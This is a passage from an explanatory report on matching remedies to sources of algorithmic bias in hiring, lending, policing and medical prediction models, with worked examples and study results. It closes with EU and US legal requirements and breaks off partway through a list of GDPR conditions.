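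The experiment also examined a common element of bias training, the implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can. Their speed indicates how strongly they associate, for example, a racial group with high or low status. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates, rather than afterwards, chose against racial stereotypes about 13 percentage points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift also depended on the status of the job, not on the AI's advice, so it is weak evidence that training helps people resist a biased system. It did not always favour minority candidates either, since participants who took the test first chose Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs.

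Explaining the AI's recommendations has had mixed results. In the research Wilson and colleagues review, explanations sometimes reduced people's reliance on bad advice, and they helped more when the task was difficult.

Another option is delayed advice, in which reviewers record a decision before they see the recommendation. Forced reasoning requires them to write down their reasons before they can accept the recommendation. Both give people a chance to form their own view, but Wilson and colleagues tested neither. Their results offer some indirect support for delayed advice, because people who saw no recommendation chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. Reviewers could still abandon a sound first decision when they see the advice, but the company can measure this by comparing first and final decisions for each group.

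A human reviewer is most useful when they have information that the system lacks, enough time to use it and the authority to overrule the system. Even then, the company should correct biased recommendations, since neutral ones led to equal treatment in the experiment. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) calls for more impact assessments. A hiring assessment should test the recruiters and the screener together, because testing the screener alone would not show how often recruiters follow its mistakes.

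### Feedback loops

A feedback loop can preserve a bias in old records even when there is no underlying difference. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a model of one officer and two districts. Each day, the officer visits one district, chosen at random with probability proportional to its number of recorded incidents. The officer records any crime found there, which makes later visits to that district more likely.

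Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, and an officer who visits either one has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Because of past policing, the record shows 60 incidents in District 1 and 40 in District 2. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer will make about 600 visits to District 1 and find 60 crimes, and about 400 visits to District 2 and find 40. The record will then show 120 incidents in District 1 and 80 in District 2. The split is still 60% to 40%, but more data now seem to support it.

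Ensign and colleagues proved that the system never learns that the districts have equal crime rates. The long-run split is random, and its likely range depends only on the starting record. If the record begins with one incident in each district, any final split is equally likely. The result is worse if the crime rates differ even slightly. With a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

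The remedy is to discount incidents that the police found because they were there. When an officer finds a crime, the system discards the record with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. If District 1 gets 90% of patrols, the system keeps 10% of the crimes found there and 90% of those found in District 2. Over 1,000 days with a 10% crime rate in both districts, the officer finds about 90 crimes in District 1 and 10 in District 2, and the system keeps about nine of each.

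The general argument is short. If $p$ is District 1's share of patrols and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the chances of finding a crime on a visit, the expected numbers of new records per day are

$$p\,\lambda_1\,(1-p)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)\,\lambda_2\,p$$

Both contain $p(1-p)$, so their ratio is $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, the true ratio of crime rates. The system could instead keep every record and divide each record's weight by the district's share of patrols, as in inverse-probability weighting. Crimes that residents report need no discount, because these reports don't depend on where the officer goes. Adding them to the data without discounting the officer's discoveries weakens the loop but doesn't stop it.

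The researchers tested the correction on data from Oakland. The two regions with the most police records had 609 and 379 past incidents, but estimates of drug use implied that the first should get only 56.7% of patrols. Without the correction, the model eventually sent every patrol to the first region. With it, that region's share settled around 56.7%. The researchers also applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol by filtering its input data, which a police force could do without the vendor's help. This moved the results close to the right split, but they varied a lot between runs.

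This correction depends on the strong assumptions that patrols find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rates. Semsar and colleagues describe another simulation, based on Bogotá, in which the software used only victims' reports. It predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, whatever the actual crime rate. Discounting the police's own discoveries wouldn't fix that, because the error is in the reports.

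Giving up predictive software would not remove the loop either, because hot-spot policing in Baltimore also amplified its own errors. On average over the 300 days, PredPol gave Black and White neighbourhoods the most similar shares of patrols in five of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol could do worse in the long run because it amplified bias faster, but not all of their measures showed this. In five settings, the racial gap in patrols changed fastest under a hot-spot method that used one month of records.

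### Outcomes seen only for accepted people

Lenders and employers face a similar loop, because they see outcomes only for the people they accept. If the screener wrongly rejects most of group B, the later data contain few examples that could correct the error.

This also distorts fairness tests. *Fighting Sampling Bias* explains that testing a credit model on accepted borrowers makes it look better than it is, because an earlier model rated those borrowers as safe. Staff can make the problem harder to fix. If they overrule the model because of a court judgment that isn't among its inputs, Kozodoi notes, the missing outcomes depend on something the data don't contain. A lender should therefore record every override and the reason for it.

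Fairness software may not adjust for missing outcomes by default. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) compared methods using real loan applications with simulated approvals and defaults, so they could be tested on all applicants as well as on funded ones. It concluded that developers need to account for missing outcomes both when building a model and when evaluating it. Fairlearn, a popular fairness package, offered no adjustment for them at the time.

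The most direct remedy is random exploration, or approving some applicants at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) gives an idea of how many more loans would default. Kreditech, a German lender, had granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants, and these loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans approved in the usual way. If 10% of loans approved in the usual way default, 1,000 random loans would produce about 170 defaults instead of 100.

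A lender can reduce this cost by exploring only among people it would otherwise reject. If it would normally reject 5,000 applicants but approves a random 2% of them, it makes 100 extra loans, and each borrower represents 50 of those applicants. It can lower the cost further by making these loans small, although people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones. Borrowers who default can also end up worse off, so the cost to the lender isn't the only consideration.

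Exploration can also target the people about whom the model knows least. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large US firm. A standard model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired, $\hat{p}$. Their exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, $\hat{\sigma}$, multiplied by a number $c$ that sets how much it explores:

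$$\text{score}=\hat{p}+c\,\hat{\sigma}$$

Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 20%. The first resembles many past employees, so the uncertainty is 3 points. The second has an unusual background, so the uncertainty is 10 points. With $c=1$, the full uncertainty is added to each estimate, giving scores of 23 and 30, and the second applicant gets the interview. The firm then learns from the result, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks.

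| Who selects for interview | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, although it had no diversity target. It led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, but it still did much better than the recruiters. The firm had not interviewed everyone the models chose, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how many would have been hired. All three of their methods favoured the models over the recruiters. The outcome the model predicted was the firm's own hiring decision, so if interviewers were biased, the model would learn from that bias too.

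A lending simulation suggests that a system can balance exploration against long-term fairness. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), each borrower has a ten-point credit score that rises after a repayment and falls after a default. The proposed method had outcome data only for the people it accepted, yet it was as fair over time as a comparison method that had it for everyone. It achieved this partly by accepting riskier applicants, which made the accepted and rejected groups more alike. Real credit histories are much more complicated than this score.

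Few remedies for feedback loops have been tested with real users. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviews studies that tested remedies over repeated rounds of use. Of the 347 papers screened, 24 were suitable, and 22 of those concerned recommender systems, which select films, songs or products to show people and learn from their reactions. Ten studies included tests with live users, but only three of those measured fairness. At least two of the three concerned unfairness to new or little-known items, not to groups of people.

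Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining. A developer should therefore simulate several rounds of retraining before launch and repeat the fairness test each time the system learns from its own results.

### Bias hidden by averaging across jobs

One vendor may supply screening tools to hundreds of employers. If an auditor combines the results from all the employers, opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose 100 people from each of groups A and B apply for each of two jobs. The tool recommends 60 people from A and 42 from B for the first job, and 42 from A and 60 from B for the second. In total, it recommends 51% of each group, although B's rate for the first job is only 70% of A's.

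In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied a real system and found bias that did not appear in pooled figures. They obtained data from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

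For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants. Employers usually rejected the others without further review, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average.

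The researchers used the four-fifths rule, a US guideline. Under this rule, a position shows "adverse impact" on a group if the group's recommendation rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. They applied the rule first to all the applications together, then to each position that had enough applicants of known race. The ratios in the table compare each group's overall recommendation rate with that of White applicants.

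| Group | Overall recommendation rate | Ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | – |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | – |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

The pooled ratios are all well above 0.8, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results. But about one in four applications from Black people went to a position with adverse impact on Black applicants. If the models for such positions had recommended everyone at the highest group's rate, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have succeeded at this stage. Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid the problem in every field except architecture and engineering.

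These figures probably understate the problem, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four groups and the researchers excluded positions with too few people of known race. The data don't show who was suited to each job, so it is unclear from them whether the cause was biased examples, poorly chosen games or a real difference between applicants. Other vendors' tools may behave differently.

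The results also show the limits of testing before launch. Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model in advance, and an outside team paid by the company confirmed that the seven models it inspected had constraints against adverse impact. Actual applicants may have differed from the people pymetrics used to check its models, but Bommasani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The remedy is to audit at the level where people make the decisions. A recruiter fills a particular position, so the auditor should compare groups within that position. Pooling positions can also cause false alarms. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20%. If 150 applicants from group A apply for the first job and 50 for the second, and group B's numbers are reversed, the pooled acceptance rates are 65% for A and 35% for B, even though each job accepts both groups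 at the same rate.

Auditing by position leaves fewer people in each comparison. To check whether a difference between recommendation rates $s_A$ and $s_B$ could be chance, the researchers calculated

$$z=\frac{s_A-s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants and $\hat{s}$ is the rate for both groups together. A value of 1.96 or more counts as significant. If a model recommends 60% of A and 40% of B, $z$ is 1.5 with 30 applicants in each group and 2.8 with 100. An employer with few applicants can combine several rounds of hiring for the same position, provided that the model hasn't changed.

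When an audit tests hundreds of positions, some will look biased by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used a stricter threshold to limit the expected share of false alarms. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 10.6%. An auditor who wants to find every position that deserves a closer look might prefer the looser threshold. Repairs can still focus on a subset of positions, since fewer than a quarter of the affected positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black people.

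The study also found that people were turned down for every position they applied for more often than chance would predict, which no audit of a single position could reveal. Of people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had rejected 42% of its applicants at random, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one employer.

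Some people may have been poor candidates for every job they chose, which the researchers could not measure. However, they asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against assuming that a shared algorithm is harmful merely by analogy with farming, where a single crop can fail all at once. Repeated rejection is still worth measuring, and usually only the vendor can do so, because each employer sees only its own applicants.

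### Who should act, and what appeals can fix

Vendors and employers each have information the other lacks. In the pymetrics data, employers decided whether the vendor could ask applicants about race, and about 60% of applicants had no race on record. The researchers could not tell how hiring managers had used the recommendations. A contract can divide the work by who has the information.

| Task | Vendor | Employer |
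|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Disclose the jobs and people on which it tested the model | Test the model on its own applicants |
| Monitoring | Compare groups for each position and count people whom every model rejects | Record applicants' groups, recruiters' overrides and new employees' performance |
| Incidents | Warn every customer that uses the same model | Report the problem and suspend the model if necessary |
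| Appeals | Correct faulty data about the applicant | Reassess the applicant without showing the reviewer the score |

Incident reports matter most when several employers share a model. If one employer reports that the model undervalues group B, the vendor can check for the same fault at the other employers before they find it themselves. But a count of complaints is a poor measure of bias, because a group that complains less will seem to have fewer problems. Crime reports distorted the software's results in the Bogotá simulation for the same reason.

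Appeals have a similar weakness. Suppose the hiring company's screener wrongly rejects 150 of B's 300 qualified applicants and none of A's. If 10% of those 150 people appeal and every appeal succeeds, the company corrects 15 decisions and leaves 135 in place. B's true positive rate rises only from 50% to 55%. Many applicants don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and few can tell whether its decision was wrong.

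The case for appeals rests more on reasoning than on measured effects on groups. Appeals let individuals correct errors, and successful appeals can help identify a cause. If most successful appeals came from B's applicants with average CVs, the company would have a reason to recheck the labels for similar people. It should also reassess a random sample of applicants who did not appeal, since they may differ from those who did.

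An appeal must be able to correct the stored data as well as the decision. If a technical fault spoiled an applicant's game results, one employer could reverse its rejection while the same results continued to count against the applicant with other employers. The vendor would have to delete the results and let the applicant play again.

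## Does matching the remedy to the bias work?

The table pairs common sources of bias with the remedies that fit them. Several of the wrong remedies are tempting because they narrow a measured gap, but they leave its cause in place.

| Source of bias | Remedy that fits | What a developer must know | Usual wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrepresentation | More records of the group | That the group's labels are sound | Copying the same few records |
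| Selection bias | Tracing or weighting for missing people | Each kind of person's chance of being recorded | Collecting more data through the same filter |
| Label bias | Relabelling | Correct labels for a sample | Rebalancing the groups and keeping the labels |
| Wrong outcome | A label closer to the real goal | What the decision is for | Predicting the old outcome more accurately |
| Measurement bias | Recalibrating or replacing the instrument | True values for some members of each group | Deleting the protected attribute |
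| Shortcut | Worst-group training | Which shortcut the model uses | Balancing the data by sex or race alone |
| Aggregation bias | Separate or partly shared models | That the same input means different things | Worst-group training of a single model |
| Shifted scores | Recalibration or group cut-offs | Each person's group, and outcomes for a test sample | Moving cut-offs when the ranking is poor |
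| New setting | Testing on the people the system will serve | Results by group at the new site | Relying on the original test |
| Automation bias | Fairer recommendations | How often staff follow the system | Adding a reviewer and changing nothing else |
| Feedback loop | Discounting the system's own discoveries, or random exploration | How decisions affect what gets recorded | Retraining on the newest records |

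These pairings follow from how each bias arises, but that doesn't prove they work in practice. A direct test needs a bias with a known source and correct answers to compare the results with. Real datasets rarely have either, so researchers usually add a known bias to clean data.

### When a constraint recovers the right model

In 2020, the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can undo certain biases. Their main result concerns equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. They also proved a version for equalized odds that applies when the data are missing some of one group's positive examples.

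To see how the equalized odds version works, suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200. The best possible classifier, $h^*$, accepts half of each group, and random noise makes 20% of the labels disagree with it. The data then lose a random four-fifths of B's positive examples.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| A, accepted by $h^*$ | 320 | 80 |
| A, rejected by $h^*$ | 80 | 320 |
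| B, accepted by $h^*$ | 16 (originally 80) | 20 |
| B, rejected by $h^*$ | 4 (originally 20) | 80 |

Ordinary training would produce a model that rejects everyone in B, because that makes 20 errors on B's remaining data, while $h^*$ makes 24. But $h^*$ still has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, a model that rejected all of B would also have to reject all of A, which would make 420 errors in total. Since $h^*$ makes 184, training with the constraint selects $h^*$.

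The proof assumes that the groups have equal true rates and equally noisy labels, and that there is unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens without these conditions. The software adds a chosen bias to clean training data, applies a remedy, and compares the model's decisions with those of $h^*$ on clean test data. In the main simulation, 20% of people belonged to the minority group and 40% of all labels were noise.

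Even a seven-parameter model needed a lot of data. With 300 training examples, the constrained model agreed with $h^*$ on 84% of decisions, averaged over different amounts of missing data. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training still did better when 20% or less of the minority's positive examples were missing. Many real datasets are small and only mildly biased, so the constraint might not help them.

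Unequal true rates caused a bigger problem. If $h^*$ accepts a share $p$ of a group and a share $\eta$ of the labels is noise, its true positive rate on those labels is

$$\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{(1-\eta)\,p}{(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)}$$

With 40% noise, this is 60% for a group in which $h^*$ accepts half and 86% for one in which it accepts 80%. The best classifier therefore violates the constraint, so constrained training rules it out. In the simulation with these rates, the constrained model agreed with $h^*$ on only 42% of decisions about the minority, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

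Label noise that differs between groups has the same effect. If 40% of labels are wrong in one group and 20% in the other, and $h^*$ accepts half of each, its true positive rates measured against those labels are 60% and 80%. Akpinar and colleagues found that agreement for the minority fell as the difference in noise levels grew. The constraint also couldn't make up for missing information. Agreement for the minority was 69% when 99% of that group was removed from the training data regardless of label, and 64% when one of the model's three features was missing for the whole group.

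Testing on biased data can hide such failures. In another of their examples, removing the correlation between group and the other features seemed to help more on biased data as the bias increased, but it did not significantly improve performance on clean data.

### The same remedies with different causes

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* includes *Bias on Demand*, a 2023 study by Joachim Baumann and four colleagues that applied the same remedies to gaps with different causes. In simulated college admissions, a gap in test scores came either from a real difference in skills or from a test that understated one group's skills. In simulated lending, a gap in repayment records either reflected a real difference or arose because bank staff were more lenient with men over deadlines, which gave equally creditworthy women worse records.

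The researchers either left the protected attribute out of the model or kept it and set a separate cut-off for each group to equalize acceptance rates or true positive rates. They measured the results against the true outcomes.

| Cause of the gap | Attribute left out | Equal acceptance rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference in skills | No effect | Achieved, but less accurate | Achieved with no loss of accuracy |
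| Test understates skills | Creates a gap and lowers accuracy | Little to correct | Little to correct |
| Real difference in repayment | Equalizes acceptance rates | Achieved, but less accurate | Achieved with no loss of accuracy |
| Records understate repayment | Corrects the bias | Corrects the bias | Fails |

Leaving out the protected attribute had no effect when skills really differed, because the test scores still reflected the difference. It caused harm when the test was at fault, because a model given each person's group can learn that the same score means more skill in one group than in the other. It worked in both lending cases because the other features did not depend on sex, so the model had no other way to learn the gap in repayment.

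Equalizing true positive rates failed on the faulty lending records because the developer had to calculate them from those records. Whether the method fails depends on which labels are wrong. On the hiring company's Record 1, the managers' errors were unrelated to the strength of the CV, so a correct screener still had equal true positive rates. In the lending simulation, the errors affected women who were only just creditworthy, which distorted the rate for women.

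The two successes on the faulty records also depended on how the researchers simulated the error. They lowered every woman's underlying score by the same amount on average, which a group cut-off can reverse exactly. They note that cut-offs would be less effective if the error depended on other features. Where a gap was real, narrowing it by one measure widened it by others, so knowing the cause did not settle which measure to equalize.

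In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) generated loan applications with controllable biases and applied remedies before and during training. They used a form of Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, to show how each remedy changed the model's use of those inputs. A developer could use this method to check whether a remedy had reduced the model's reliance on a suspected proxy or had only changed the final decisions.

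### Synthetic data and real patients

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested 12 remedies on synthetic and real medical data. Its software applies remedies to the data, the training or the outputs, alone or in combination, and works with seven kinds of model. It pairs each remedy with a bias, for example SMOTE with an imbalance between groups, and separate models with aggregation bias.

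They based the synthetic patients on data about glaucoma, an eye disease, and gave each dataset a bias that one of the methods was meant to correct. To create label bias, for instance, they distorted labels near the boundary between positive and negative cases, where their version of massaging changes labels.

The real task was to predict which of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, would have a stroke within two years. Fairness was measured across combinations of race and sex. The table shows average changes relative to models without a remedy, and a negative number in the first two rows is an improvement.

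| | Synthetic, one method | Synthetic, combination | Stroke, one method | Stroke, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds difference | −0.0175 | −0.0331 | +0.0720 | +0.1627 |
| Demographic parity difference | −0.0153 | −0.0285 | +0.0608 | +0.1589 |
| AUC | −0.0014 | −0.0125 | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy | −0.0036 | −0.0206 | −0.015 | −0.0262 |

On the synthetic data, combinations of methods narrowed the gaps almost twice as much as single methods but lost more accuracy. Results varied widely, and some combinations narrowed the gaps less than a single method did. On the stroke data, only 22.3% of runs with one method and 26.2% of those with a combination reduced the equalized odds difference. On average, the remedies made the models less fair and less accurate.

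The averages are the safest figures to use, because some rows in the paper's tables of best results disagree with its table of models without remedies. Even the synthetic averages support matching only modestly. The researchers built each bias to suit a method, so the results mainly confirm that the methods work as intended. They don't show how much worse a developer would do with a method that didn't fit.

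### Why the stroke results were worse

One explanation is that nobody knew the source of the bias in the stroke data, since the researchers tried methods without first diagnosing it. If only a few of the 12 methods suited that source, most runs should have failed. The low success rate is therefore evidence against applying remedies at random, but it is compatible with the pairing table.

The data could also have contained several biases at once, as Fawkes and colleagues found in most of the standard fairness datasets they examined. Hospital records, for example, can miss patients who rarely see a doctor and also contain less accurate diagnoses for some groups. Correcting one bias could then expose or worsen another.

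A third explanation is the difference between the patients used for development and those used for testing.

| | Development | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| States | Wisconsin, Minnesota, Arizona, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Texas | Florida, Michigan, Georgia, Illinois, Alabama |
| Start of the two-year period | 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 |
| Patients | 8,777 | 2,383 |
| Black patients | 9.2% | 28.5% |
| Had a stroke | 7.1% | 14.8% |

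A group cut-off that balances errors in one population may not do so in another where strokes are twice as common. Weights based on one mix of patients may also be wrong for another. The synthetic tests did not include this change of states and years.

Chance probably added to the variation. The test set had 679 Black patients, or about 340 of each sex. If 14.8% of them had strokes, each true positive rate for Black men or women was calculated from about 50 people, with a standard error of around 7 percentage points. But chance should narrow gaps about as often as it widens them, so it doesn't easily explain the large average increase.

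The study can't separate these explanations because all of them apply to the same test. A useful next step would be to test the remedies on patients held back from the development states. If the remedies narrowed the gaps for those patients but not for patients in the other states, the change of population would be the likely cause of the failure. If they failed in both groups, the methods probably did not fit the bias. Adding a known bias to the stroke data would then show whether the matching method could remove it from realistic records.

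### Combining remedies

A system can have several sources of bias, so it might make sense to use several remedies. Some research on hate speech detection supports this. Fillies and colleagues describe work by Park and others (2018), who tested three remedies for unequal treatment of gendered terms and got the largest improvement by using all three. They also describe a system by Feldman and Peake (2021) that used one remedy at each stage and generally outperformed models with a single remedy.

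Medical results are less consistent. Souligne and colleagues cite a comparison by Dehghani and others (2025) on breast cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's disease, in which combining methods did not reliably balance fairness and accuracy better than using a single method. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* also found that combining changes to training with adjusted outputs added little in its tests on tabular data.

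Remedies can interfere with each other when they correct the same fault. If every score in group B is five points too low, recalibrating the scores and also lowering B's cut-off by five points gives B an unjustified five-point advantage. A developer can avoid this by measuring the gap again after each remedy and setting the next one to correct only what remains. Remedies for different faults are easier to justify together. For example, a company could relabel its old records and also hide the score from recruiters until they have made a first decision.

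With at most one method per stage, FairSelect's 12 methods allow 107 combinations for each kind of model. If a team tries them all on one test set, the best result may rank first by luck. The team should therefore choose a combination on one set of people and measure its effect on another, ideally from the place where it will use the system.

### Language models as an alternative

Some developers now give tabular records to a language model instead of training a conventional classifier. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight remedies for each approach on six tasks from datasets on income, reoffending and credit. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, received each record as text, along with 16 examples from the training data. The remedies for the language model changed which examples appeared in the prompt or how they were labelled.

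Conventional methods were fairer and more accurate. Their demographic parity gaps were 48.3% smaller on average, their gaps in true positive rates were 59.6% smaller, and their accuracy was 11.1% higher. The researchers repeated the income tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, all far stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer language models may do better.

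Earlier studies had reported good results for language models partly because they used test sets with equal numbers from each combination of group and label. When Li and colleagues switched from such a test set to one with the data's natural proportions, the average demographic parity gap more than doubled. A hiring company that tested its screener on a balanced set could underestimate the gap in the same way.

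The conventional methods had also learned from all the training data, while the prompted language models had only 16 examples. Fine-tuning two language models on the full data removed that disadvantage. When the researchers first corrected the data with methods designed for conventional classifiers, the fine-tuned models' gaps in true positive rates were 54% smaller than those of the prompt-based remedies and about 40% smaller than after fine-tuning alone. Remedies for data can therefore remain useful when a company changes the type of model. However, these fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer than the conventional methods, and each run took 1.1 hours and cost $8.32 on average.

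A remedy's effect also depended heavily on the task. On the reoffending data, adversarial debiasing cut the gap in true positive rates between racial groups from 0.236 to 0.113, but it raised the gap between the sexes from 0.221 to 0.269. On the income data, it cut the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates from 0.181 to 0.048 but more than doubled the gap in their true positive rates, from 0.096 to 0.218. An average ranking of methods would hide these reversals. The tests used recorded labels, so they can't show which changes actually made decisions fairer.

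### Guides for choosing a method

Developers often ask for help with this choice. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used fairness software. The developers most often changed the training procedure, typically by adding a fairness constraint. The researchers also analysed 4,212 posts about the software and found that users struggled to decide what fairness meant in their case, which method to use and how to check the result.

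*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that they focused more on methods and algorithms than on the root causes of bias. Few of the proposed solutions were close to ready for industry use.

Some guides are organized by type of bias. In a 2022 survey of hate speech detection, Garg and others identified seven types and listed strategies for each. A developer who suspects that annotators misjudge a dialect can look up that type of bias and find remedies for it. Fillies and colleagues object that this arrangement makes it hard to find one method that addresses several biases. Their guide is organized by method, and lists the biases each method might reduce, the stage at which it acts and whether it needs data on people's protected attributes. This suits a developer who suspects several biases, but the developer still has to identify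 which ones are present.

A guide can also pair a bias with a remedy that doesn't remove it. FairSelect lists massaging as a remedy for label bias, but on Record 1 massaging equalized the recorded rates without reducing the number of wrong labels. Massaging works only if it changes the labels that are wrong, and a useful guide would include that condition.

*BiMi Sheets* documents the assumptions behind each bias mitigation method. A sheet has six sections: basic details such as version and licence, how the method works, where it acts and with which models, the definition of fairness it uses, its software requirements, and the datasets on which researchers have tested it. An online collection started with 24 sheets. The sheets are partly meant to help developers avoid the "portability trap", reusing a method in a setting it doesn't suit.

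Bias remedies need better documentation. The sheets' creators checked the online documentation for 20 methods in five software packages, and for 13 of the methods it was unclear whether they could handle more than two groups. Other limits are easy to miss. For example, one program that removes correlations with a protected attribute runs with any model but works best with linear ones.

Developers can use a sheet to rule out a method that won't run on their data or that needs information they lack. But the sheet has no field for the source of bias, so the hiring company can't use it to decide whether to correct labels or trace missing applicants. Adding a field for the biases a method assumes, and those that would make it fail, would help. Data Bias Profiles could then help developers choose which entries to check first.

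The paper on *BiMi Sheets* cites research on what developers say they need, but it doesn't report a test of whether the sheets lead to better choices. Researchers could run such a test with the sandbox approach by giving teams datasets with different hidden biases and realistic notes on how the data were collected, and letting half of the teams use a guide. They could then compare the teams' models on complete, correctly labeled data that the teams had not seen.

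## What the law requires and permits

A remedy can fit the source of a bias and still be illegal. If a test scores everyone in one group too low by the same amount, lowering that group's cut-off fully corrects the bias, but US law forbids employers to set different test cut-offs by race or sex. Laws can be compared by whether they require an organisation to look for bias, whether they require it to reduce any bias it finds, and which remedies they name or forbid. The table shows the law as of December 2026 for software that screens job applicants.

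| Law | Duty to look for bias | Duty to reduce it | Remedies named or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, by "appropriate measures" | None named |
| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | No express duty | Liability for unjustified disparities | Forbids changing test scores or cut-offs by group |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | No | None |
| California employment regulations | No, but testing counts as evidence | Liability for discrimination | None |
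| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | No new duty | Data correction and human review, from January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial text of the amended Act, defines providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The hiring company would be the provider of a screener it built itself and the deployer of one it bought.

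Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, but the Act doesn't list these measures. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes the practical side of this duty as completely undefined.

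Several provisions do point to particular sources of bias, though, and not all of them are in Article 10.

| Provision | What it covers | Source of bias it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(c) | How people labelled and cleaned the data | Label bias |
| Article 10(2)(d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Wrong outcome, measurement bias |
| Article 10(3) | Data that are representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | Underrepresentation, selection bias, label bias |
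| Article 10(4) | The place and setting in which people will use the system | New setting |
| Article 14 | Awareness of automation bias among those who oversee the system | Automation bias |
| Article 15(4) | Biased outputs that influence later inputs | Feedback loops |

The provision on errors gives the hiring company a reason to relabel Record 1 instead of rebalancing it, since rebalancing leaves all 150 wrong labels in the data. The reason is weak because a provider can argue that it removed as many errors as it reasonably could. A voluntary European standard may eventually specify more fully what "appropriate measures" means, but its current draft also lets the provider choose the remedy.

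### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company needs only an ordinary legal basis to compare men and women.

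The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission into a new Article 4a. It also extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

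- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
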